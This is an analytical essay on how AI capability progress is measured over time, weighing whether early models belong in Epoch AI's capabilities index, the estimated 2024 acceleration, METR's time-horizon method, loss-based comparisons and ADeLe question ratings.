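| Result | Models from 2023 onwards | With earlier models |
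|---|---|---|
| Progress at the frontier, in units per year | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Acceleration found in 2024 | 1.95 times | About 1.7 times |
| Forecast for the frontier in late 2028 | About 4.5 | About 3.8 |

Including early models lowers the frontier's rate of progress from about 13 ECI points a year to 10, converting at 24 ECI points per unit. Ho and colleagues also checked how well the trends with and without early models would have predicted the year after September 2024. Both forecasts were too low, and the one that included early models was further off.

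Ho and colleagues describe the findings as similar overall. With or without the early models, the results show steady growth with a faster stretch at the end, but the change in slope is not trivial. When they instead dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the start date moved the estimate just outside that range.

### Why the slope falls while its interval narrows

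The slope is lower mostly because a longer series contains more of the slow period before April 2024, so it does not mean that progress before 2023 was unusually slow. In the main analysis, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, and a single straight line through both periods gives roughly their average. If the frontier had risen at the slower rate from the start of 2020 until April 2024, and at the faster rate after that, its average pace up to GPT-5's release in August 2025 would be 0.43 units a year. Counting only from the start of 2023, the average would be 0.53. The gap between these two averages is roughly three-quarters of the difference between 0.42 and 0.55.

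Adding the early models reduces the interval's width from 0.22 to 0.09, even though their scores are the least reliable in the dataset. This apparent gain in precision arises mainly because their release dates are far from the average and an ordinary regression ignores the uncertainty in their capabilities.

The interval is also hard to trust because it describes the slope of a straight line, but the same data show a bend in 2024. With enough data, an analyst could estimate the average slope of a bent series very precisely and still make bad forecasts with it. The two intervals in the table overlap only between 0.45 and 0.46, which makes sense if they describe averages over different periods.

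### The steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-5

In the rerun by Ho and colleagues, the model they call GPT-3 scores 1.01, GPT-4 scores 1.62 and GPT-5 scores 2.61. This suggests that GPT-5 was a larger advance on GPT-4 (0.99 units) than GPT-4 was on GPT-3 (0.61 units). Many people had the opposite impression, and Ho and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI released so many notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3. They also warn that the estimates for the earliest models are especially unreliable.

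The speed of the first step depends on the date assigned to "GPT-3", which Ho and colleagues do not give. Their "GPT-3" is text-davinci-001, one of the later InstructGPT models. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and announced InstructGPT in January 2022, according to The Decoder.

| Step | Gain in units | Years | Units per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 to GPT-4, if the first dates from May 2020 | 0.61 | 2.8 | 0.22 |
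| text-davinci-001 to GPT-4, if the first dates from January 2022 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 0.99 | 2.4 | 0.41 |

With the 2020 date, progress nearly doubled in speed after GPT-4. With the 2022 date, it slowed by about a quarter.

The right date depends on which version the scores come from. If they come from the GPT-3 paper, the entry should be dated 2020 and renamed. If someone tested text-davinci-001 itself, the entry should be dated 2022. If the scores are a mixture of the two, no single date is correct. Databases sometimes give a substitute model the date of the original. For example, in a table of METR's results, Epoch AI dates davinci-002, the later replacement for GPT-3, to 28 May 2020.

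The size of the first step is uncertain too. An estimate of 1.01 converts to about 112 on the ECI. In a later fit, Epoch AI put a model it calls InstructGPT 175B, dated 27 January 2022, at 104.6, with an interval from 80 to 112. It may not be exactly the same version. If it is, the step to GPT-4 was about 21 points, almost as large as the 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which leaves little support for the claim that the second step was much larger.

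### Do equal distances mean equal gains?

Comparing the two steps also assumes that a unit means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability meets this condition. Temperature does, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. On Lewis's account, the ECI is like IQ. An IQ test can show that one person scores higher than another, but the claim that 85 to 100 is as big a difference as 115 to 130 comes from how psychologists built the scale.

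The distances between models on the ECI come from the S-curve in its equation. If every benchmark could have a curve of a different shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models, and an analyst could stretch or compress parts of the scale as long as that order stayed the same. For instance, taking logarithms of the three GPT estimates turns the steps of 0.61 and 0.99 into steps of 0.47 and 0.48. The choice of logarithms is arbitrary, but it shows how easily a change of scale can nearly remove the difference between the two steps.

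The objection has limits, since Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their ranks, and accepts that other reasonable curves would leave the broad picture much the same. Lewis is more worried about changes in the benchmarks. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Some of the 2024 acceleration could therefore come from a change in what the index measures.

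A steeper slope does not create an acceleration on its own, because the fit estimates a slope for each benchmark. It would do so only if the S-curve were the wrong curve to fit or the newer tests measured different skills. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and settling the dispute would require refitting the data with other curves and other sets of benchmarks.

This also applies to a series that starts in 2023, so it isn't a special reason to leave out early models. But a longer series spans more generations of benchmarks, so the distances between its scores depend more on the assumption. Time lags are safer to report because they need only the order of the models. In the extended fit, Google's PaLM from April 2022 has an ECI of 114.6, and Meta's Llama 2-70B, released fifteen months later, has 113.6. Allowing for the wide intervals on both scores, one can say that a model with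 public weights took roughly fifteen months to come close to PaLM, without deciding how much capability a point represents.

*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests avoiding the single number, for example by putting sample outputs from different models side by side. For GPT-3, these outputs would have to come from saved answers, such as those from HELM.

### The acceleration of 2024 and the choice of start date

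*AI capabilities progress has sped up* is the best-known extension of the ECI itself. To include early models, Epoch AI dropped the 2023 cut-off and accepted pre-2023 models with as few as three scores, although every model that set a record had at least four. Only two models from 2019 and 2020 qualified, so the series begins in December 2021. It covers 149 models, 17 of which set a record when they came out.

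Epoch then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint, and tried 5,000 possible dates for it. The best was 8 April 2024, with a pace of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break, in points per year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break, in points per year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
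| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The whole interval for the ratio is above 1, which supports an acceleration, but the acceleration could be anywhere from modest to very large. In repeated resampling of the records, a trend with a break scored better than a single line about 90% of the time on one standard criterion and 80% on another that penalises complexity more heavily.

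When Epoch AI announced the result, it warned that the early estimates are very uncertain and that readers should be careful with anything from before 2023. The intervals in the table seem to understate this uncertainty. Epoch computed them by resampling the models and refitting the lines, which changes the set of models but not their estimated capabilities.

A rough calculation shows how much those estimates matter. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, has an ECI of 109.0, with an interval from 89 to 116. Between GLaM and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the frontier rose by 7.8 points a year. If GLaM's score were at the bottom of its interval and GPT-4 Turbo's were unchanged, the pace would have been 16.4 points a year, and there would be no acceleration. But the errors of older models tend to go in the same direction. The pace would be 11.9 with both models at the bottom of their intervals and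 5.7 with both at the top, and either would still leave an acceleration.

### What a cut-off at 2023 does to the earlier pace

Epoch AI says that leaving out the data from before 2023 would not substantially change its conclusions, but it does not publish the slopes without that data. A series that starts in January 2023 has only fifteen months before the break. GPT-4 had the highest score for nearly a year of that time, until Claude 3 Opus exceeded it by less than one point in February 2024.

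The table uses the published estimates to show how much the earlier pace depends on which early models are included. It gives the slope of a straight line fitted to successive records up to GPT-4 Turbo, which was released the day after the estimated break. Unlike in Epoch's fit, this line does not have to meet the line after the break.

| First model in the line | Released | Pace up to April 2024, in points per year |
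|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.1 |

Starting the line from Gopher gives almost exactly the pace Epoch found, while starting it from GPT-4 makes it look as if models barely improved before April 2024. The line from LLaMA-65B is so steep only because that model came out 18 days before GPT-4 and its ECI was 17 points lower.

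LLaMA-65B was probably never at the frontier. In the extended fit, five models from before 2023 have higher estimates, including GPT-3.5, PaLM and Chinchilla (a DeepMind model from March 2022). A cut-off at January 2023 excludes those models, so LLaMA-65B wrongly counts as a record. The early models can therefore be useful even with wide intervals, because they help to show which models from 2023 belong in the trend.

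Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses ECI scores from 2023 onwards, plus one older point, GPT-3.5. It fits eight trend shapes to the data up to a given date and compares how well they predict the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also did well. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it had little chance of detecting any.

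In September 2026, Epoch AI went back to the standard index without extending it and found gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. It started the earlier trend at GPT-4, which it judged to be the first real frontier model in the standard data. Starting there avoids the problem with LLaMA-65B, but it also makes the subsequent pace look slow, because GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors.

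The figure of 6 is higher than the 1.1 in the table because the non-reasoning trend continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Non-reasoning models gained 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, and another 10 in the ten and a half months after that. Progress therefore sped up in spring 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September, so reasoning models can't explain the change of pace. They may well explain the jump that followed, since their trend line starts almost 5 points above the non-reasoning one.

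| Analysis | Start of the series | Faster pace relative to slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with early models | 2019 | About 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, extended index | December 2021 | 1.85 times |
| Ho and colleagues, main analysis | 2023 | 1.95 times |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Over 2 times |

All four find an acceleration, and their estimates of its size grow as the start date gets later. The methods and data also differ, so the start date may not explain the whole pattern. But GPT-4's long lead would produce this pattern, because it slows the earlier trend most when that trend includes little other data.

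### How good are the reasons for including early models?

The main benefit of a longer baseline is that the estimated pace before 2024 no longer depends on the year GPT-4 held the record. This benefit is smaller than the added length suggests, because the four records from before 2023 (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) all fall between December 2021 and March 2022. The next record, GPT-4, came a year later.

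GPT-3.5 also strongly affects this part of the chart. Its estimate is 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. Chinchilla and PaLM came out within three weeks of Epoch's date for GPT-3.5, and neither counts as a record because GPT-3.5 is ahead of them. OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for more than one version. If the scores come from a later version than the one Epoch dated, both Chinchilla and PaLM should have been records, and the frontier rose more gradually than the chart shows.

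A longer baseline could also help show whether the acceleration was sudden or gradual. Epoch AI acknowledges that its search for a single breakpoint is a simple case and that real accelerations might be more continuous. With fifteen months of data, it is hard to tell a sudden change from the late part of a gradual one, but several years of data could suffice if the early estimates were good enough. In the extended analysis, Epoch AI compared the broken line only with a straight one, not with smooth exponential growth.

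The reader who commented on the index's launch wanted early models for a different reason, to check that the method still works after a whole generation of benchmarks has saturated. The extension is mildly encouraging. Adding the old scores hardly changed the ranking of the other models, and the largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 97th to 102nd place. The early models' index scores are also in a believable order, with Gopher at 104, Chinchilla at 111, PaLM at 115 and GPT-4 at 126.

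Still, a believable order is a weak test, because the method could get the order right and the distances between models badly wrong. A stricter test would take models from 2023 and 2024 with good scores on both old and new benchmarks, delete their scores on the new ones, and see whether the old scores alone put them in the same place. This would show whether the link between old and new benchmarks works for the models it depends on. The test needs no early models, and researchers could do it with data they already have.

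Including early models should also give analysts less freedom to pick a start date that suits them. Ho and colleagues say they published the rerun because the cut-off is an additional choice, and such choices risk overfitting the data. The table of starting models shows that this concern is justified, since moving the start by 18 days changes the earlier pace from 9.5 points a year to 1.1.

But extending the series also requires choices. Epoch had to decide how many scores an early model needs and what to do with two isolated models from 2019 and 2020. Its three analyses of the acceleration each start with a different model (Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). There is a sensible reason for each start, but a critic could still object to the inconsistency. Publishing results for several start dates would answer that criticism better than choosing any single date, early or late.

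### How good are the reasons for leaving them out?

Epoch originally worried that noisy points would mislead people. In the extended data, for example, OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model from May 2022, has an ECI of 50 and an interval from 10 to 119. Someone who saw only the point would conclude that the model was far behind everything else, but its scores give almost no information about where it stands.

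However, the release date is a poor guide to which estimates are noisy. The same table from Epoch AI includes these models:

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 | 18 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 114.6 | 99 to 119 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 96 to 117 | 21 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.0 | 90 to 114 | 24 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82 to 110 | 27 |
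| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 91.4 | 66 to 101 | 35 |
| Phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 84.9 | 33 to 100 | 67 |
| OPT-1.3B | May 2022 | 50.3 | 10 to 119 | 109 |

PaLM's position is about as certain as Llama 2-70B's, which the index has always included. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, has an interval more than three times as wide as PaLM's but passes the date rule because it came out in 2023. These intervals come from the older method and leave out differences in preparation and prompting that probably affect PaLM more. Even so, a limit on interval width would keep misleading points off the chart better than a limit on date. A maximum width of 25 points would keep PaLM and GPT-3.5 and remove Gopher, OPT-1.3B, and the weaker models from 2023.

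Ho and colleagues also say that early models are less representative for forecasting. This is reasonable, because a forecast for 2027 depends mostly on the recent pace, and what happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3 has little bearing on it. Their own check supports this, since the trend that included early models predicted the following year less accurately than the trend without them.

That check fitted a single straight line, though, and the line may be more to blame than the early models. A more recent case helps to separate the two. The extended series ends in December 2025, and its last record is Gemini 3 Pro, at 154 in November. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in early September 2026. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro, the different paces predict the following for that date:

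| Trend | Points per year | Predicted frontier, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line with early models (Ho and colleagues) | 10 | 162 |
| Straight line from 2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 13 | 164 |
| Pace after the break, with early models (Epoch AI) | 15.5 | 166 |

The most accurate prediction comes from a series that includes early models but allows the pace to change. This test covers only one model, and the index has changed a little since then. But the result fits the explanation that early models hurt a forecast when the analyst fits a single straight line to early and recent models. If the analyst allows a break in the trend, early models have little effect on the estimated recent pace, and therefore on the forecast.

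Leaving out early models saves work and is harmless if the goal is only a forecast. But omitting them makes it harder to tell whether progress has accelerated, because it removes most of the evidence about the earlier pace.

### Compromises between including and excluding

Publishing both versions is the easiest compromise, and Ho and colleagues have already shown how. It works well for results that are nearly the same in both, such as the finding that progress accelerated in 2024. For results that differ, it at least shows readers that the answer depends on the start date. Giving the pace before and after the break for each version would be more informative than giving one average slope, because the averages differ even if the underlying trend is the same.

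Showing wide intervals on the chart addresses Epoch's worry more directly, but the intervals need to be prominent. A bold dot on a thin grey line still draws attention to the dot. For models such as OPT-1.3B, a chart could show only the interval. Each early model also needs a label with its exact version and the source of its date, because a twenty-month error in the date of text-davinci-001 changes the apparent trend more than most errors in its capability would.

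Analysts can also include early models but give them less weight. If the weight is inversely proportional to the square of the interval's width, GLaM counts for about 3% as much as o3, whose interval is only 5 points wide. GLaM would hardly matter in a single line fitted to the whole series. In a line for the years before the break, it would still count for almost half as much as GPT-4, whose interval is 18 points wide. Weighting therefore limits the early models' effect on the recent trend while still letting them inform the earlier trend, where they are most useful. It does not correct errors that the early models share, so an analyst would still have to try different links between the old and new benchmarks.

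Epoch AI could compare these options by repeating the forecasting test from its April report with series that start in 2019, December 2021 and 2023, with and without weights, and comparing the forecast errors over the next six months. If forecasts from the longer series were no less accurate, there would be little reason to keep the early models out of the fit. If they were less accurate even with a break in the trend, Epoch could leave the early models out of its forecasts and still show them on the chart.

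## Are there ways to measure early models without old benchmark scores?

Researchers have tried three ways to put models of different ages on one scale without linking them through old benchmarks. They have timed people on very easy tasks, measured how well each model predicts a fixed text, and rated questions by the abilities needed to answer them.

### Very short tasks and human working time

METR's time horizon originally had the same gap as the ECI. Its tasks, which took skilled people between a minute and 30 hours, were too hard for almost every model before GPT-4, so the series began in 2023. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the horizon doubled about every six months for models from 2023 and 2024, but about every three months for models from 2024 alone. Kwa, West and colleagues thought this rate was too unstable to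 extrapolate, so they decided to extend the series to earlier models.

To measure early models, METR wrote 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). Some are multiple choice, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, or which team should investigate an alert. Others ask for one missing word of code or the answer to a simple arithmetic problem. METR wrote the tasks before seeing how any model did on them, and developed the prompt on a separate set. METR employees did each task three or four times in a web app built for this purpose, because METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every timing.

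The horizon comes from this equation:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The equation resembles the ECI's, but a task's difficulty is the logarithm of t instead of a value estimated from AI scores. METR therefore doesn't need bridge models. GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be on the same scale even if no task is informative about both, because people have timed the tasks that suit each model. Adding an early model also doesn't change other models' horizons, whereas it can change their ECI scores.

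The table takes its success rates from Kwa and colleagues and its horizons from a copy of METR's original data in *AI Doubling Rate*. HCAST is the main set of longer tasks.

| Model on the chart | What METR ran | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-2 | 40% | Assumed to be 0% | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | davinci-002 | 65% | 0% | 8.9 seconds |
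| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 95% | 1% | 36.3 seconds |

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had been withdrawn, so Kwa and colleagues at METR ran the replacements that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and gave them the originals' release dates. GPT-2 can only read a short text at once, so it could not attempt the longer tasks. The researchers gave it zero on those tasks because the far more capable davinci-002 had also scored zero. This assumption seems safe, and removing the zeros had a negligible effect on the results.

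### What the early points contribute to the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and published new doubling times. The brackets give 95% intervals where METR reported them.

| Models included | Doubling time in days, original tasks | Doubling time in days, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| From 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
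| From 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

With the enlarged set, including the three early models lengthens the doubling time from 131 days to 197. As with the ECI, most of this increase comes from averaging a slower period with a faster one. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the horizon grew 15-fold in 37 months, doubling every 287 days.

METR did not run the early models on the enlarged set, partly because they would have needed a substantially different setup. Instead, it joined their old estimates to the new ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-3.5 did not change. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from ninefold to sixfold without any new evidence about GPT-3.5.

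These doubling times also predate a correction that METR (2026) reported in March. Fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, so it hardly affects a trend that spans more than twelve doublings.

Kwa and colleagues checked the early points by fitting a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 without the SWAA tasks. In this trend, the time horizon doubled every 172 days, compared with 207 days for the whole period from 2019, a difference within the margin of error. Extending the 172-day trend back from GPT-4 would give GPT-2 a horizon of 0.8 seconds, a third of its measured value.

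The enlarged set makes the agreement much worse. Extrapolating back from GPT-4's revised horizon at 131 days per doubling gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.08 seconds, too short for a person to do anything. Even 161 days, the slow end of the interval, gives only 0.3 seconds. So either progress was slower before 2023, or the short tasks make GPT-2 look far more capable than the longer tasks would.

### Criticism of the early part of the curve

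In a METR (2026) post on the method's limitations, one of the main authors also says that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K. The author adds that this doesn't matter much, because the long-run slope is similar whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds.

A rough calculation supports the reply for the long run but not for the early years. A line from GPT-2 to GPT-5 has a doubling time of 162 days if GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds and 196 days if it is 3 seconds. A line from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 has a doubling time of 182 days in the first case and 313 days in the second. Anyone who wants to know how fast AI progressed before 2023 therefore needs a fairly accurate estimate of GPT-2's horizon.

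GPT-3.5's horizon is also uncertain. It completed nearly all SWAA tasks, which take at most 30 seconds, and almost no HCAST tasks, most of which take more than four minutes. Its success rate must therefore fall below 50% somewhere between those lengths, where METR has very few tasks. If the true horizon were two minutes instead of the estimated 36 seconds, the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 would be 199 days, and GPT-4 would be less than one doubling ahead of GPT-3.5.

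GPT-4 also falls in a part of the scale where a large gain in time horizon may reflect only a small gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result makes it hard to conclude much from the exact distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

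Differences in how human task times were measured may contribute to the flat stretch. METR staff watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took 25% to 75% of the time. The SWAA timings exclude most of this overhead. If overhead makes up half the human time on tasks at GPT-4's level, excluding it would halve GPT-4's horizon and remove one doubling from its lead over GPT-3.5.

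The people also differed, since employees did the short tasks and outside contractors did most of the long ones. On a few real problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The SWAA tasks require no knowledge of a particular codebase, so the gap between employees and contractors should be much smaller on them, but nobody has measured it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic timing error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This suggests that errors affecting all tasks alike have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change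 the doubling time. A difference between the people who timed the short tasks and those who timed the long ones could also change it.

The answer format probably also affects the early models. METR doesn't correct for guessing, which raises the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the multiple-choice tasks. But these models had less practice with multiple-choice questions than later ones, so their scores may understate what they knew. Kwa and colleagues say that not correcting for guessing doesn't meaningfully affect their results, which is probably true of the long trend. For the early models alone, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

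### Could METR's method cover more early models?

Only three models cover the years from 2019 to 2022, but researchers could add others with little effort. The 249 human attempts at SWAA tasks would total only about two hours even if each had lasted 30 seconds, and most were probably much shorter. Researchers could test any early model with public weights. They could not test Google's Gopher and PaLM, whose weights are not public, or retest davinci-002, which OpenAI has since shut down.

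Filling the gap between 30-second and four-minute tasks would also take little work. If four people each did 60 new tasks averaging two minutes, the timing would take eight hours in total. Writing good tasks would take longer, but they would make it much clearer where GPT-3.5's successors and the stronger open models of 2022 and 2023 belong.

Connecting these models to current ones takes the most time and money. METR's original study used 2,529 hours of human attempts, nearly all on longer tasks, and roughly 52,000 H100-hours of computing, or about $104,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, according to a co-author of the study replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Evaluating one more model typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion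 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR also has more pressing problems at the top of the scale, where it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Someone else is more likely to extend the early part of the series.

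### Prediction error on a fixed text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If p is always 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if p is always 25%, the loss is 1.39. Both old and new models produce these probabilities, so researchers can compare the models by their loss without finding tasks that suit both.

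In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. These measured how well language models predicted text from WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text). They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Ho is also the lead author of the paper behind the ECI.

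That interval covers very different amounts of progress. If the computing power required halved every 8 months, it would have fallen by a factor of 70 in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It would have fallen by a factor of 11 if it halved every 14 months, and by a factor of about 900 if it halved every 5 months.

The result also measures efficiency rather than capability over time. The best models improved because developers used better methods and far more computing power, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues find that the extra computing power contributed more. Estimating the pace at the frontier would require plotting the lowest loss achieved by each date. The data end in 2023, so they also can't show whether progress sped up in 2024.

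*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes even the steady halving. It finds that the gains from better methods depend strongly on how much computing power developers use. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which developers adopted after DeepMind's Chinchilla. GPT-2 was already a transformer and Chinchilla came out in 2022, so on this account methods improved little between the two, which a smooth average over the decade would hide.

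### Why lower loss does not convert simply into capability

Small changes in loss can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, a model must get every one right, and each step depends on predicting one word:

| Probability of the right word at each step | Loss on those words | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

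The first improvement lowers the loss by 0.17 and the second by 0.04, but the second adds more to the chance of success. Progress would therefore appear to slow on a chart of loss but speed up on a chart of solved problems.

Averaging over a whole text causes another problem, because predicting most words depends little on any one skill. If one word in a thousand requires arithmetic, raising the probability of the right answer on those words from 10% to 90% lowers the average loss by just 0.002. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in arithmetic.

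Comparing losses across models also has practical difficulties. Different models split text into different pieces, so analysts have to convert the loss to a common unit, such as loss per character. Wikipedia is a standard source of training data, so some models may have memorised parts of WikiText. Testing on text written after the newest model was trained would avoid this, but that text would contain names and events that an early model could not know about. Further training for chat can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text without making it less useful.

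Still, measuring loss takes by far the least work of these methods, because it needs only one pass over the text for each model and no human timings or grading. It would work for GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and later open-weight models, including small ones that score at chance on most benchmarks. Interfaces to closed models often don't return the necessary probabilities, so the series would have to track open models, which are usually behind the frontier.

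### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a different approach, called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe). A language model rates questions on 18 scales, most of them cognitive abilities or fields of knowledge, using written descriptions of each level. On a knowledge scale, a level 1 question requires elementary school knowledge, while a level 5 question requires graduate education or more. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the ADeLe collection has 16,108 questions from 20 public benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

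Researchers then run a model on the questions and estimate, for each scale, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Each estimate uses only the questions whose level on that scale is at least as high as on any other. The ratings don't depend on which models take the test, so adding GPT-2 would not change GPT-5's result. A score also has a concrete meaning, unlike an ECI value.

In a later analysis, researchers combined the 18 scales into ten groups and plotted the scores of 21 models against their release dates. Straight lines fit the record-setting models well in every group except Attention and Scan, which concerns finding relevant information. In 2023 or 2024, the leading models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 on the scales where the two could be compared.

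One of the scales, Volume, is close to METR's measure. It rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, and over most of the scale each level represents a tenfold increase in that time. A straight line on Volume therefore means that task length grows exponentially, as METR found. At the pace METR measured since 2023, a model would gain one level about every 14 months, and at the pace since 2019, about every 21 months. Comparing the slope of the Volume line with those two figures would be a better check than noting that both trends are exponential.

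The other scales have no such unit, so a straight line on them is weak evidence of steady progress. The researchers acknowledge that a linear regression can't detect a change of pace, although they saw no sign of one. Their other caveats mainly concern the strongest models. No question is rated above level 5, all the questions are text-only and allow no tools, and important model families such as Claude are missing.

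ADeLe has so far added little to the history before 2023, because all the milestones the analysis dates come later. To include an early model, researchers would have to run it on the questions, with enough of them at the lowest levels to place such a weak model. The existing ratings save some work, but running and grading thousands of questions still takes much more work than measuring loss.

### Do the methods agree about the years before 2023?

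Only METR's short tasks and the legacy benchmarks give estimates that we can compare directly. On METR's joined series, the horizon doubled every 231 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and every 131 days for models from 2023 onwards, which is 1.8 times as fast. Epoch AI's extended index also gives a ratio of about 1.8, but the match is partly a coincidence. Epoch's slower period runs from December 2021 to April 2024, while METR's starts almost three years earlier and ends a year earlier. The two ratios also measure different things, and nobody knows how many points on Epoch's index should correspond to one doubling of the horizon.

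A comparison of individual steps makes the agreement look weaker. The METR figures in this table count doublings of the horizon:

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second step relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with early models | 0.61 units | 0.99 units | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, extended index | 21 points | 24 points | 1.1 |
| METR, original tasks | 5.2 doublings | 4.7 doublings | 0.9 |
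| METR, enlarged set | 4.6 doublings | 5.9 doublings | 1.3 |

Some of the spread may come from differences in the version of GPT-3 used in each row. But METR's two rows use the same GPT-3 estimate, and the first step is larger before METR changes its tasks, while the second is larger afterward. The choice of tasks within one method matters about as much as the choice of method.

Epoch's extended index and METR's time horizon also differ on how fast models improved in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about 7 points higher on Epoch's index, a typical gain for the slow period. METR's time horizon doubled about every 144 days that year, nearly as fast as it has since. However, GPT-3.5 has a wide interval on Epoch's index, and its time horizon falls in the gap between METR's short and long tasks, so neither estimate is strong evidence about a single year.

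The two methods' agreement on the general direction is some evidence for it. METR wrote its own short tasks and kept them private, so memorised answers can't explain the results, and it used the same prompting method for all three early models. It links short tasks to long ones using human completion times, which don't depend on the bridge models that the ECI relies on. An error in GSM8K's answer key, for instance, could not affect both series.

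Their independence is limited. Both include very few early frontier models, most of them from OpenAI, and versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could be confused in either. Both also use multiple-choice questions, which later models have been trained more on. ADeLe takes its questions from public benchmarks, so it is also affected by test preparation and adds less independent evidence than its different scale suggests. Prediction error can be measured without test questions, but a separate study is needed to show how loss relates to the skills the other methods measure.

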